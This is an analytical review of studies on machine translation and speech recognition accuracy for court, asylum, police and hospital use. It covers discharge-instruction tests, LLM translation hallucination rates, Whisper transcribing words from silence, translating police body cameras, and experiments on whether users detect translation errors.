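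One power of attorney gave an agent "full authority" in "all legal matters". In GPT-4's translation, the signer grants "the other person" the right to act in "legal matters". Altakhaineh and colleagues object to "right", which they consider less precise than "authority" in Jordanian law. Omitting "full" and "all" seems at least as serious, because those words set the limits of what the agent can do.

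Other complaints are about tone. GPT-4 rendered a clause that Jordanian law "shall govern" an agreement in words closer to "will be under the laws of Jordan". A court might dislike the phrase but would be unlikely to misunderstand it. The study doesn't count errors, so we can't tell how many were like the missing "reasonable" and how many were like this one. One of its three authors, a legal scholar, did all the grading. The human translations also served as the benchmark, and Jordanian institutions had already approved them, so they were very unlikely to be rated worse than the machine translations.

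For asylum, translation into English matters more, since applicants' statements are usually translated in that direction. *Machine translation output for Arabic-to-English translation of legal texts* tested ChatGPT and Gemini on three Arabic memorandums of association, the founding documents of companies. It found 425 errors in ChatGPT's translations and 597 in Gemini's, but ChatGPT often omitted part of the source text. Nothing in the translation shows that text is missing, so a system that omits less could be safer even if it makes more errors in total.

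Few of these tests use documents from criminal cases. In one that does, *Avaluació de la traducció automàtica neuronal de documents judicials*, Vigier-Moreno and Pérez-Macías (2022) used DeepL, Google Translate and the European Commission's eTranslation to translate a Spanish remand order, which keeps a suspect in custody before trial, into English. They wanted to know whether the software could help court translators. That is an easier standard to meet than producing raw output a defendant could rely on, because a translator can correct a flawed draft.

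Legal text also seems harder for current models to translate than most other text, at least in a language with little training data. In *LaoBench*, error rates were highest for legal, administrative and culturally specific text. The errors included wrong terminology, omissions, hallucinations and the wrong level of formality.

### Hospital instructions as the nearest substitute

Tests on rights warnings and asylum statements seem to be rare. A partial explanation for rights warnings is that the text hardly changes, so police can use an existing professional translation. *Miranda Warnings Translations*, from NAJIT, the association of American court interpreters and translators, offers police such translations. This explanation doesn't apply to asylum statements, which are different every time.

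Llop said in February 2025 that there were no quality benchmark datasets for legal translation. Health researchers have more data to work with. *OpenWHO* (2025), for instance, contains 26,824 sentences of health education material with translations, in more than 20 languages. Hospitals have also tested translation software on discharge instructions, the sheets that patients take home.

Medical discharge instructions resemble court notices in that they tell a layperson what to do, when to come back and what to watch for, and a mistake can cause harm. They contain less legal vocabulary, so an engine that translates them well may still fail on a court form. Poor results are stronger evidence, because an engine that cannot translate "come back on Thursday" is unlikely to translate "you may appeal within 15 days" correctly.

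In an early test, Google Translate's accuracy depended heavily on the language. For *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021) used it in 2019 and early 2020 to translate 20 common instructions into seven languages. They then asked 20 bilingual volunteers, none of them health workers or professional linguists, to explain in English what each translation meant. The translations kept the original meaning in 94% of the Spanish judgements, 90% of the Tagalog, about 82% of the Korean and Chinese, 78% of the Vietnamese, 68% of the Farsi and 55% of the Armenian. In an instruction about pain relief, one Armenian translation replaced "ibuprofen" with "anti-tank missile".

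Overall, 17.5% of the judgements were that the translation had lost the meaning, yet the average ratings for fluency, adequacy and meaning were all above 4 out of 5. The invented rights notice likewise scored 4.2 despite a loss of meaning.

The 55% figure for Armenian is based on two volunteers and 20 sentences, with a margin of error from 38% to 71%. Google has also changed its engine since the test. The figure is now mainly useful as evidence that a tool with a good record in Spanish can fail badly in another language under the same test conditions.

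Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, ran a stronger test at Seattle Children's Hospital. They divided 34 instruction sheets that the hospital had issued into 148 sections of about 30 to 80 words. Professional translators and Microsoft's Azure translation engine each translated every section into four languages. Other professionals graded the translations without knowing which were done by machine. The table gives the share of translated sections with at least one clinically impactful error, meaning one that could harm the patient or impair or delay care.

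| Language | Sections, machine | Sections, professional | Whole sheets, machine | Whole sheets, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

The software did about as well as the professionals in Spanish when compared section by section. Eight of its sheets had a serious error, compared with four of the professionals', but with only 34 sheets this difference could be chance. Its Somali translations were unusable. The graders found errors such as "changes in poetry" for "changes in sensation", and a "test tube" in place of a feeding tube.

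The graders also judged some errors by the professional translators to be serious, so it would be unfair to compare software with a perfect translator. The graders may have been strict, since they marked a serious error in more than half of the professionally translated Chinese sheets.

The hospital had tried to improve the engine by giving it professionally translated documents. In preliminary tests, this helped only the Vietnamese version. Microsoft did not offer the option for Somali, which needed improvement most. The result is relevant to immigration offices because ICE developed its interview tool with Microsoft Azure, though the tool may use a different model.

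### Language models on the same task

The Seattle hospital chose a dedicated engine partly because its staff feared that a language model would hallucinate. Other hospitals have tested language models, with better results.

Kong, Fernandez and colleagues found in *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation* that ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate each translated at least 90% of sentences correctly in Spanish and Chinese. *Beyond translation*, a review of AI interpreting in healthcare, reports about 89% for ChatGPT-4 and about 80% for Google in Russian. Up to 6% of the Russian instruction sheets contained a potentially harmful error. Russian has plenty of training text, so a shortage of data probably doesn't explain the lower accuracy.

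In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, a hospital's medical translators reviewed machine translations into Albanian, Portuguese and Vietnamese. They found no harmful errors in ChatGPT-4's translations, and its Albanian was better than Google Translate's. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026) had Spanish-speaking doctors and medical interpreters check Claude Sonnet's translations of 100 instruction sheets. The reviewers judged the translations accurate.

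These results seem to conflict with the Seattle figures. In Chinese, Kong and colleagues found at least 90% of sentences accurate, while Martos and colleagues found serious errors in 52% of sections. Differences in software, documents, graders and unit of measurement explain some of the gap. For example, if each sentence has a 90% chance of being right, a section of four sentences has about a one-in-three chance of containing an error. The difference between the two studies' figures therefore doesn't measure how much the software improved.

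### Languages common in asylum offices

None of the 2025 and 2026 hospital tests above covered Pashto, Dari, Haitian Creole, Tigrinya or an Indigenous language of the Americas. Somali is the closest comparison because it has many speakers among refugees and little training text. Its 92% is therefore a much better guide to the risk in a Tigrinya interview than the 7% for Spanish. But the Somali figure comes from one engine in one hospital, and a newer language model might do far better.

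The 2019 Farsi result is also relevant to Dari, since both are varieties of Persian. The first worksheet that Taira and colleagues made with Google Translate came out reversed and illegible because Farsi runs from right to left, so nobody could judge its wording. Volunteers also pointed out differences between the Persian of Iran, Afghanistan and Tajikistan. An official who picks "Persian" from a menu for an Afghan applicant may not know that there is a choice between varieties.

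*Tigrinya Neural Machine Translation with Transfer Learning for Humanitarian Response* (2020) describes the system behind what its developers called the first neural Tigrinya-to-English translator. Training the system on several languages first, to make up for the lack of Tigrinya text, raised its BLEU score by 1.3 points and its chrF score by 3.1. Neither score measures how many of the dates and family relationships in a statement the system would translate correctly, which an asylum office would need to know. The developers planned to ask native speakers later how useful the system was for humanitarian work.

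### The claim that models hallucinate in 33% to 60% of translations

In November 2026, *AI Translation Hallucination Hits 60%, Risks Patients* (Voss, 2026) reported that language models "hallucinate in translation at rates between 33% and nearly 60%". These rates come from a test by researchers mostly at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. The test used only sentences on which a model had already failed, so the rates don't apply to ordinary text.

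Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Multilingual LLMs*, built the test as follows.

1. They collected about 4 million English texts, each to go into one of 11 languages.
2. Four commercial models translated all of them, which produced about 16 million translations.
3. Three models acted as judges, and a translation became a candidate if at least two of them flagged it as a hallucination.
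4. Professional linguists checked the candidates. The final set has 5,435 hallucinations, or roughly one for every 3,000 translations.
5. Seventeen models then translated the English texts behind those 5,435 failures.

In the last step, GPT-4o-mini did best, hallucinating on 33% of the texts. Most of the other models were below 58%, but one small model reached 84%. These rates apply only to texts on which one leading model had already hallucinated, so they don't measure how often users will encounter hallucinations. Using such texts is a sensible way to compare models, because the best ones hardly ever hallucinate on older tests and so score about the same.

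Slator's *Alibaba Flags Hallucination Risks in Multilingual AI Translation* reported that the older tests had become too easy. It also said that "even top-tier models continue to hallucinate frequently", which is misleading without an explanation of the selection step.

Among the paper's unselected texts, the hallucination rate was highest for those under 50 characters, at about 0.24%, or one in 400. It was lowest between 100 and 499 characters and rose again for longer texts. Very short texts give the model little context, which is a concern for roadside use, where a question such as "Can I search the car?" has 21 characters.

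Even so, the 0.24% rate covers only hallucinations, which Wu and colleagues counted as invented details, repeated words, untranslated text and output in the wrong language. Other errors, such as a dropped "not" or the mistranslation of *buscar*, would not count. About two-thirds of the failures from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash were in the wrong language, which a reader would usually notice. Invented details are harder to spot. In one example, a speaker said they "got" a television box for upstairs, but in the Chinese translation they had bought it on the shopping site Tmall.

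The 0.24% could also be too low. The researchers checked their judging models against the linguists only on the 5,435 confirmed hallucinations, which the models had helped to find. This check shows that the models recognise those cases consistently, but not how many others they missed among the 16 million.

All 11 languages have plenty of training data, and every text was originally in English. Rates may be much higher elsewhere. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) found that some older systems hallucinated in well over 10% of translations in certain language directions, mainly with low-resource languages and when translating out of English. A newer dataset, described in *HAT* (Chatterjee, Li and colleagues, 2026), may help developers detect hallucinations. Professional translators marked the unfaithful words in about 351,000 samples from 38 language pairs.

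### Clean text and imagined consequences

The Seattle test's rates can be compared across languages because the graders marked the same instructions in each language and did not know which translations the software had produced. The gap between Somali and Spanish therefore can't come from harder documents or a prejudice against machines.

But the documents in these tests mostly use standard language and spelling, and people do not necessarily write to officials that way. In *LLMs in the Real World*, Court, Downing and Elsner (2026) describe a visit in September 2025 to an emergency call centre in Ohio that had begun translating text messages sent to 911. The supplier advertised 55 languages and used Microsoft Azure. Two colleagues who work with refugees tested the system in Arabic and Nepali, using phrases based on real text messages.

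The call centre's translation system could handle only Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety, which Arabic speakers rarely use in text messages. It could read Nepali only in the Devanagari script, but most Nepali speakers in the area belong to a Bhutanese community that texts almost entirely in Latin letters. The colleague who tried it in Nepali was not sure how to use a Devanagari keyboard. The system could have scored very well on a conventional test in well-edited Nepali even though the people it was meant for could not use it. The supplier had not given the call centre any test results.

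An asylum applicant who types a statement on a phone may write in the same way, and so might someone who sends a threatening message that later becomes evidence in court.

The graders also have to estimate harm without observing it. In Seattle, translators and paediatricians estimated what each error might do to a patient, but no patient received the machine translations in the test. Medical consequences are fairly predictable from the sheet, since leaving out a rescue medicine is dangerous for almost anyone who needs it. In an asylum claim, the harm can depend on what else the applicant has said. A grader might reasonably call "we" for "I" a minor error without knowing that the applicant told an interviewer she was alone.

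## Tests of speech recognition and spoken translation

In tests of written translation, the software receives the exact words, but in a conversation it must first recognize them from speech. Accuracy figures for written text therefore usually overstate how well the same software works when an officer speaks into a phone.

### How the errors add up

Suppose speech recognition gets 95% of sentences right, and the translation engine correctly translates 97% of those. The share that comes through intact is 0.95 × 0.97, or about 92%. A synthetic voice that garbled one sentence in a hundred would lower it to 91%. Even at 92%, if errors occur at random, the chance that a 20-sentence roadside conversation comes through intact is about one in five.

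In practice, errors cluster in particular speakers and settings. A driver who mumbles beside a motorway may lose many sentences in a row, while a clear speaker in a quiet office loses none. The calculation is also strict, because it counts a sentence as lost if any part of it is wrong, even though many mistakes do no harm.

Developers usually measure errors by word instead of by sentence. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. A system that gets most words right can still make mistakes in most sentences. *More Than Just a Body Camera*, published on *Officer.com*, gives a transcription accuracy of "over 90%" for a Motorola police microphone. If the company means 90% of words, and the errors fall at random, only about 35% of ten-word sentences would be free of mistakes.

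Some newer systems use a single model to turn speech directly into text or speech in another language. They don't translate from a separate transcript, so errors in one can't carry over into the translation. Such a model can in principle use the speaker's tone, which a transcript mostly loses. It can still confuse similar sounds, and its mistakes may be harder to trace. Ding (2026), in *Machine interpreting competitiveness*, points out that direct models can display a transcript too, so text on the screen does not prove what the system translated from. A court's log of recognised words would therefore be weaker evidence if the court had used a direct model.

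### "Do I need to have an attorney here?"

*United States v. Smith*, a federal case in Michigan, involved a speech recognition error but no translation, because everyone spoke English. Two detectives in Taylor interviewed Smith in August 2025, the day after his arrest. He later faced charges of child sexual exploitation. The detectives gave him a printed copy of his Miranda rights, and he initialled each right.

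Prosecutors supplied an AI-generated transcript in which Smith said, "But I need to have an attorney here." Judge Terrence Berg listened to the recording and found that Smith had asked, "Do I need to have an attorney here?" No court reporter had checked the transcript, which prosecutors had provided only to help people follow the audio. eDiscovery Today's *AI-Generated Transcript Mistake Doesn't Impact Court Ruling* (2026) quotes the judge's order of 15 June 2026.

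The difference mattered because police must stop questioning a suspect who clearly asks for a lawyer, but may continue if he only raises the possibility. The sentence in the transcript was at least arguably a request, while the question on the recording was not. The judge ruled that Smith had waived his rights and refused to suppress his statements. Patrice (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Gave Defendant His Constitutional Right To Counsel*, thinks the law is more at fault, because it makes it very hard for an ordinary person to ask for a lawyer in the right words.

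The software's mistake here favoured the suspect, but the opposite mistake would turn a request for a lawyer into a question, and a detective relying on the translation would continue the interview. Such a mistake is easy to make in Spanish, because *Necesito un abogado* ("I need a lawyer") and *¿Necesito un abogado?* ("Do I need a lawyer?") contain the same words. Only the speaker's tone distinguishes them, so the recognition software has to punctuate them correctly.

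### Noise, accents and several voices

Researchers have tested Whisper, OpenAI's free speech recognition model, in many conditions because it is so widely used. Zolkepli (2026) tested one version, large-v3, in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* and found a word error rate of 3.5% on clear English readings and 34.5% on speech with added noise. Noise probably explains only part of that gap, because the same version had an error rate of 31.8% on ordinary Malaysian speech without added noise, and the noisy clips may have used similarly difficult speech.

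The Malaysian result is also the best available evidence on speech that mixes languages. Zolkepli notes that Malaysians routinely switch between Malay, English, Mandarin and Tamil within a sentence. Many migrants also mix languages when they talk to officials. The test does not separate the effect of mixing from that of accent or recording quality.

Software that supports a language may not support all its varieties. Spulak found in May 2025 that a Microsoft help page for quick speech recognition listed only two of 23 varieties of Spanish, those of Spain and Mexico. Software made for Mexican Spanish will recognise much of what a Cuban or Honduran says, but the list does not show how much the software will miss.

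When several people talk, software also has to identify who said what. Researchers at Northeastern University found that AI transcripts of police body-camera footage often get the speakers wrong, according to Northeastern Global News' *AI turns bodycam footage into text. Can it keep the speakers straight?* (2026). If an officer says "You had the knife" and the transcript has the suspect saying "I had the knife", the wrong speaker label and the wrong pronoun together turn an accusation into a confession. If only the label is wrong, the suspect seems to accuse someone else. A machine-translated police stop is even harder to transcribe, because the recording also contains a synthetic voice repeating what both people say.

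### Pauses, distress and the wrong language

In the *Carmenates* case, the trooper's phone stopped recording and began to translate whenever either man paused. Someone describing an assault or an escape is likely to pause often. The translation engine then translates each fragment without the surrounding words needed to understand it. Ding counted misplaced sentence boundaries among the recognition errors that led to mistranslations.

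Direct tests on frightened or crying speakers seem to be rare. A crying witness may speak softly, break off and start again. Each of these is known to cause errors, but the existing tests are not enough to estimate how much they reduce accuracy together.

Automatic language detection can also cause errors. *Experimenting with Machine Interpreting in the PL-EN Language Pair* (Korybski, Figiel and colleagues, 2026) found that commercial systems sometimes switched language at random in a test with Polish and English. The World Health Organization had similar trouble when it tested machine interpreting on recordings from its 2024 assembly. Recordings with two languages averaged 48% and those with more averaged 40%, on a scale where 75% was a pass, according to *AI, technology and the spoken word* (Braun and Singureanu, 2026). An officer who knows which language is being spoken can avoid the problem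 by selecting it manually.

### Words nobody said

Speech recognition software sometimes produces whole sentences when nobody has spoken. In the best-known study, Koenecke and colleagues (2024) used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a research collection on a language disorder that often follows a stroke. According to Zolkepli's summary of the findings, about 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences. About 38% of the inventions were harmful, for example because they introduced violence or false associations. Inventions were more common in transcripts of speakers with longer pauses.

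The cause resembles that of hallucination in translation. When the sound contains little information, Whisper continues with whatever text is probable.

Researchers have since tested this on recordings with no speech, where any transcribed words are wrong. Zolkepli found that Whisper large-v3 produced words for 62% of clips of room noise, 97% of music clips and 90% of clips of other sounds. A 2025 study by Barański and colleagues found a rate of 40% for the same version, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). The rates depend heavily on the choice of clips. They also apply to the model alone, whereas many products first run a program that removes sound without speech.

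Newer recognisers do better but still invent text. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for about 25% of noise-only files, and FunASR for 29%. The paper's own system did so for 4.5%, but its developers also chose the test files. Aparin, Popov and colleagues reduced Whisper large-v3's rate of invented text from 87% to 27% by adjusting the model's internal signals (*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, 2026).

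A model that invents fewer words when no one is speaking may also miss real speech. One Malaysian version of Whisper that Zolkepli tested produced words for only 17% of the room-noise clips, but it also returned nothing for 58% of clips in which someone repeated a word or phrase. A suspect's "no, no, no" could be missing from the transcript. Zolkepli got better results by training the model on both silence and recordings of people saying the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. The best version produced words for 2.4% of room-noise clips and recovered 83% of the spoken phrases, up from 70%. It still produced words for nearly half of a separate set of real recordings without voices.

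The words Whisper typically invents include repeated acknowledgements and phrases from video subtitles, such as "thank you for watching". A subtitle phrase would puzzle an officer, but an invented "okay" after a request to search a car would seem normal. No reported case has depended on such an error. A recording would reveal the error, but a log that kept only the recognised words, like California's, would show the driver agreeing.

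### Machine and human interpreters on the same speech

In the most careful recent comparison, Ding tested five commercial systems, including those in Microsoft Teams and Tencent Meeting, against 14 professional interpreters and 12 advanced students. The systems translated recordings of English speech into Chinese in real time in February 2026, after the interpreters and students had interpreted the same recordings. Half the material came from a prepared speech by Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, and half from an unscripted interview with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

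Two experienced conference interpreters, one of them Ding, marked the errors, counting five minor errors as one major error. To reduce bias, they marked the machine transcripts unlabelled and mixed with some human ones. The best system scored 7.0 errors on each half of the speech, beating 22 of the 26 people on the first half and 21 on the second. On the first half of the interview, the same system scored 14.4 and beat only three people, while the professionals averaged 7.9. On the second half, a different system did best, also with 14.4, and beat ten people, while the professionals averaged 9.1.

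Police and asylum interviews are much more like Ding's interview recording than the speech. But Ding used only one of each, and the interview was faster, at about 170 words a minute against 140. The systems also received clean sound directly from the recording, unlike a phone in a patrol car.

The systems and the interpreters made different kinds of mistakes. In the first half of the interview, the three best systems averaged 11 major errors of meaning and almost no major omissions. The four interpreters with the closest total scores averaged about six of each. When interpreters fell behind, they tended to leave something out, whereas the software kept going and changed the meaning. A listener is more likely to notice and ask about a gap than a change in meaning.

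Better speech recognition would fix only some of these errors. In the second half of the speech, recognition errors caused four of the leading system's five major errors. In the interview, they caused only 18% of that system's major errors, compared with 83% and 94% for the two weakest systems. In most of its major errors in the interview, the leading system recognized the English words correctly but mistranslated what the speaker meant by them.

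In June 2025, Korybski and colleagues got a similar result in the Polish test, which used a public lecture and questions from the audience. In samples totalling 2,073 words, two interpreters accredited by the European Union made 11 errors, students made 27, and the two commercial systems made 53 and 51. Two evaluators counted the errors without weighting them by severity.

One sentence described a family who take a child away from a Japanese woman, who then kills herself. One system produced an English translation in which "They receive the Japanese", the children come back to America, and "he commits suicide". The other system began the sentence by reading a punctuation mark aloud as "Dot". An asylum officer who heard the first version would not learn that the child was taken away and would be wrong about who died.

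Good accuracy scores may not show whether a system works well in conversation. In *Bridging the Usability Gap*, Fantinuoli (2026) accepts that some systems are approaching human accuracy on the text, but argues that they still fail to support smooth interaction, a problem he calls the "accuracy illusion". In the World Health Organization's test, for instance, some translations arrived up to 32 seconds late. After a delay that long, a witness may already be answering the next question.

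### A mock trial in English and Romanian

The test closest to a real hearing is part of *The Artificial Court Interpreter*, a University of Surrey project that runs until December 2027. Law students and native speakers acted out trial scenes in English and Romanian, with speeches and cross-examination. The researchers had given the interpreting system 400 legal terms and names but no details of the case.

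They scored the output with the NTR model, which deducts 0.25 points for a minor error, 0.5 for a standard one and 1 for a serious one. Braun and Singureanu reported these results in April 2026, with deductions per 100 words:

| Mode and direction | Wrong meaning | Omissions | All errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous, English to Romanian | 4.19 | 0.18 | 6.37 | 93.6% |
| Consecutive, English to Romanian | 2.86 | 3.77 | 8.86 | 91.1% |
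| Consecutive, Romanian to English | 3.54 | 7.55 | 12.38 | 87.6% |

In consecutive interpreting, the speaker stops and waits for the translation, as people do when they pass a phone back and forth. The system did worst in this mode from Romanian into English, which is how an English court would hear a Romanian witness. It also left out far more than Ding's systems did, so it isn't safe to assume that software will distort what people say rather than omit it. The languages, systems and mode all differed, and any of them could explain the difference in omissions.

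For comparison, Braun and Singureanu cite scores of about 98% for professional conference interpreters. A score of 88% means about six times as many deductions as a score of 98%. The comparison is rough because those interpreters worked on different speeches in another study.

When the judge's directions said that the defendant is innocent until the evidence "satisfies you", the Romanian translation said until the evidence "pleases you". Translations of the questions to witnesses were often worse, and the automatic score in the last column, COMET, did not always reflect the errors. COMET is a program trained on human ratings to assess whether a translation keeps the meaning.

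| English | Romanian output, translated back | COMET |
|---|---|---|
| "Where had you been earlier that day?" | Nothing | 36 |
| "Can you tell the court whether you have children?" | "Children." | 40 |
| "What did the officer say or do when you woke up?" | "When did you wake up?" | 76 |
| "Thank you. You may read it." | "Thank you. Maybe you read it." | 92 |

The third question is the most dangerous because it is fluent. A witness could answer "about seven" without suspecting an error, and to the lawyer, who had asked about the officer, the answer would sound evasive.

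### Body cameras that translate

Axon, the largest American supplier of police body cameras, now sells live translation on its Axon Body 4 camera. An officer presses a button twice and speaks, and the camera plays the translation aloud, then translates the reply. The officer can set the language or let the system detect it. According to Axon's *Bridging language barriers with Real-Time Translation*, the feature covers more than 50 languages, and using it automatically starts an audio and video recording.

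American police have quickly adopted body cameras that translate speech in real time. Norwalk, Connecticut, began a 90-day trial in January 2026 (*Conn. Police Chief*, 2026). Stockton, California, put the feature on more than 300 cameras in May. Philadelphia adopted it in June, before the football World Cup (6abc, *Philadelphia police adopt real-time body camera translation ahead of FIFA World Cup*, 2026), and the Delaware State Police did so in November (Peters, *DSP adds real-time translation capabilities to body-worn cameras*, 2026). An officer in Redmond has used it at a traffic stop that KIRO 7's *Redmond officer uses A.I. bodycam to translate at traffic stop* (2026) described as "rather normal".

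Police can also buy handheld translators. Police Magazine's *Vasco Electronics Adds Automatic Language Detection to Vasco Translator Q1* (2026), based on a company press release, describes one that switches languages automatically and works offline in 45 language pairs.

Axon makes modest claims about accuracy. Its product manager says that people will understand each other's "main intent" in the vast majority of cases. The company recommends the feature for low-stakes conversations in places where nobody has to raise their voice, and says it does not replace certified human translators. But at the launch in Stockton, an Axon representative said it could remove the need for an interpreter, according to Stocktonia's *Stockton police roll out live AI language translation software for body cameras* (2026). The police chief there talked about emergencies and people in distress, which are not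 low-stakes situations.

Nobody outside the companies seems to have published an accuracy test of any of these devices. A Stockton police spokesperson said there had been no "noticeable issues", but officers who speak only English would not notice most mistakes in the other language. The department has a strong practical reason to want the feature. Its only Arabic-speaking officer told Stocktonia he had sometimes driven across town to interpret for colleagues.

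An important advantage of the cameras over a phone is that they keep both the original speech and the spoken translation, so an interpreter can check them later. The judge in Kansas had no such record of what the trooper's app had displayed.

Axon lists traffic stops first among the ideal uses, which seems reasonable for explaining a broken tail light. But the searches in Kansas and Pennsylvania also began as ordinary traffic stops, and the stakes rose when the trooper asked to look inside the car. Axon's published safeguards leave it to the officer and the department to recognise when this happens and call an interpreter.

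## Whether users notice errors: experiments and surveys

An officer who speaks only English and uses a machine translation app knows what went into the app and what came back in English, but not what the other person read or said. The officer will naturally check whether the answer seems to fit the question. The trooper in the Kansas case believed that the answers he got were appropriate.

How much a fitting answer proves depends on the question. Suppose an app mistranslates one question in ten, and that a correctly translated question gets a fitting answer 95% of the time. "Yes" fits almost any yes-or-no question, so a mistranslated one might still get a fitting answer 70% of the time. The chance that the app mistranslated the question, given that the answer fits, is then

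(0.1 × 0.7) ÷ (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 8%.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that an officer's question has been mistranslated. If it is a yes-or-no question, such as a request for consent to a search, the officer learns almost nothing about the translation from a fitting answer, because a mistranslated question would probably get one too. A mistranslation of "Where did you sleep last night?" might get a fitting answer only 10% of the time, so a fitting answer would lower the chance of a mistranslation to about 1%. These percentages are invented, but the difference between the two kinds of question is real.

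### Clumsy errors and misleading ones

*Fluency Over Adequacy* (Martindale and Carpuat, 2018) reports an early pilot in which Americans read five passages of machine-translated news, presented as the work of one system. After each passage, participants rated their trust in the system, then saw a human translation and rated their trust again. Only the fourth passage differed between groups. Of the 89 people whose answers passed quality checks, 29 got a good translation of that passage, 32 a clumsy one and 28 a fluent one with the wrong meaning.

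Average trust in the system fell from 3.50 to 2.31 after the clumsy passage and recovered with the next good translation. The misleading passage had no significant effect on trust, even though participants had the correct version in front of them. Their trust in that passage rose slightly after they saw the human translation, but the change was small enough to be due to chance.

The pilot did not test whether people understood the human version, so they may not have noticed that the two versions disagreed. It used only one passage of each kind. The groups also differed from the start: 57% of those who saw the misleading passage already had a positive opinion of machine translation, compared with 31% of those who saw the clumsy one. The pilot gives reason to suspect that bad grammar damages trust more than wrong meaning does, but it is too small to confirm it.

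### How much Spanish it takes to notice

A much larger experiment took place at Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, D.C. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 452 visitors to help a fictional Spanish speaker find something she had lost there. Visitors read four short messages in Spanish, each with an English translation. For each message, they judged the translation, picked which of two photographs matched, and said how confident they were. They then learned whether their choice of photograph was right.

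The first and last translations were correct. The middle two contained errors, and each visitor got one of three kinds:

- clumsy English, such as "I touched the white speakers hanging from the aol" (the Spanish says "tree")
- a wrong meaning that did not affect the choice of photograph
- a wrong meaning that pointed to the wrong photograph.

In one message, *Había varias pantallas chicas* ("There were several small screens") became "There were several girls in glasses." One photograph showed framed screens on a wall, and the other showed a large picture of a girl wearing glasses.

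Visitors who knew Spanish well noticed every kind of error. Those with some Spanish noticed the clumsy English but not the wrong meanings. Those with no Spanish did not rate any of the faulty translations significantly lower than the correct ones, not even the clumsy ones, which native English speakers had been able to spot when the researchers prepared the test.

The result for visitors who knew no Spanish is less certain than it sounds because there were only 63 of them. About 21 saw each kind of error, and a group that small could have noticed some errors without producing a significant difference. The evidence on the photographs is stronger. Misleading translations made people with little or no Spanish choose the wrong photograph more often, while those who knew Spanish well did about as well as usual.

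Knowing some Spanish didn't protect the 353 museum visitors who had it from misleading errors. This may be the most useful finding for police, because plenty of officers know a few words. A little Spanish could even make matters worse. *Chicas* can mean either "small" or "girls", and a beginner is likely to know only "girls", so someone who recognised the word would think they had confirmed the mistranslation.

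Visitors' confidence in their choices did not vary significantly with the type of error. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people who did not know Spanish often relied on a bad translation because they could not assess it and had no other information, not because they were sure it was right. Visitors misled by an error were more likely to say they had compared the Spanish with the English, but the comparison did not help those who knew too little Spanish to judge the translation.

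Visitors were slightly less willing to use the tool again after clumsy errors (an average of 2.81 on a five-point scale) or misleading ones (2.90) than after wrong meanings that did no harm (3.00). The misled visitors were told straight away that they had made a mistake, which seldom happens to officers. If a driver misunderstands a request to search the car and says "yes", an officer who finds nothing will probably never learn of the misunderstanding.

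### Misunderstandings in a two-way chat

Unlike the museum visitors, who could not ask the Spanish speaker what she meant, people in a real conversation can ask each other, which should expose some errors. Robertson and Díaz (2022), in *Understanding and Being Understood*, studied 19 text conversations between pairs acting as landlord and tenant, client and cleaner, or parent and prospective nanny. One person wrote in English and the other in Spanish, Farsi, Tagalog or Igbo, and Google Translate translated their messages. Each pair had to settle a disagreement and agree on a time to meet, but only 10 of the 19 did both.

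Participants saw their partner's messages only in translation and marked any that confused them. Afterwards the researchers went through the transcript with each participant. Bilingual participants could now read their partner's original English, and several people discovered that they had misunderstood part of the conversation without knowing it.

Undetected misunderstandings were rare. Confusion that people noticed was more common, but their attempts to clear it up often made understanding harder. The errors people missed tended to be fluent and plausible in context, as one would expect if people judge a translation by whether it fits the context.

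Participants also had trouble telling whether an odd or rude message came from the other person or from the software. An asylum officer has the same difficulty when a translated answer sounds evasive. The officer may blame the applicant, who cannot object because they have not seen the English.

Nineteen conversations are too few to estimate an error rate, and the participants knew they were in a translation study. They could also take their time and had no reason to fear each other. A driver stopped by police at night is less likely to tell an officer that a question makes no sense.

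### Back-translation

The simplest way to look for errors is to translate the output back into the original language, which anyone can do with a free app. However, the second translation can introduce an error or hide one made by the first. The examples below use Spanish words from the American cases. The third back-translation comes from the Kansas case, and the other two are invented but plausible.

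| English | App's Spanish | Back in English | How it looks | What the Spanish is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The lawyer is free." | *El abogado es libre.* | "The lawyer is free." | Correct | Wrong: it does not mean free of charge |
| "Can I search the car?" | *¿Puedo registrar el auto?* | "Can I register the car?" | Wrong | Correct |
| "Can I search the car?" | *¿Puedo buscar el auto?* | "Can I find the car?" | Wrong | Wrong |

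In the first row, the engine picks the wrong Spanish word for an ambiguous English one. Translated back into English, that word becomes the original English word, so the two English sentences match exactly. Vague or broken output can also improve when translated back, because the engine turns it into the most probable English sentence, which may well be what the user wrote.

Back-translation raises users' confidence more than it improves their translations. In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (2021), Zouhar, Novák and colleagues asked 52 English speakers to write enquiries for web forms, such as a special request to a hotel. Software translated the enquiries into Czech or Estonian, and participants could reword their English until they were satisfied. They saw a back-translation in some tasks and different aids or none in others. Native speakers then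 graded the translations.

Participants were 0.6 points more confident on a five-point scale with back-translation, but the translations were not significantly better. Overall, confidence was only weakly correlated with quality (0.14, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match). This may be partly because most of the translations were good, which left little room for improvement.

Rewording the English sometimes improved the translation. One participant's "I teach my son English" came out in Czech with the word for an Englishman, and changing it to "English language" fixed it. Another changed "my ID has expired" to "my ID is out of date", and the Czech got worse. Neither participant knew Czech, so they couldn't tell whether their changes had helped.

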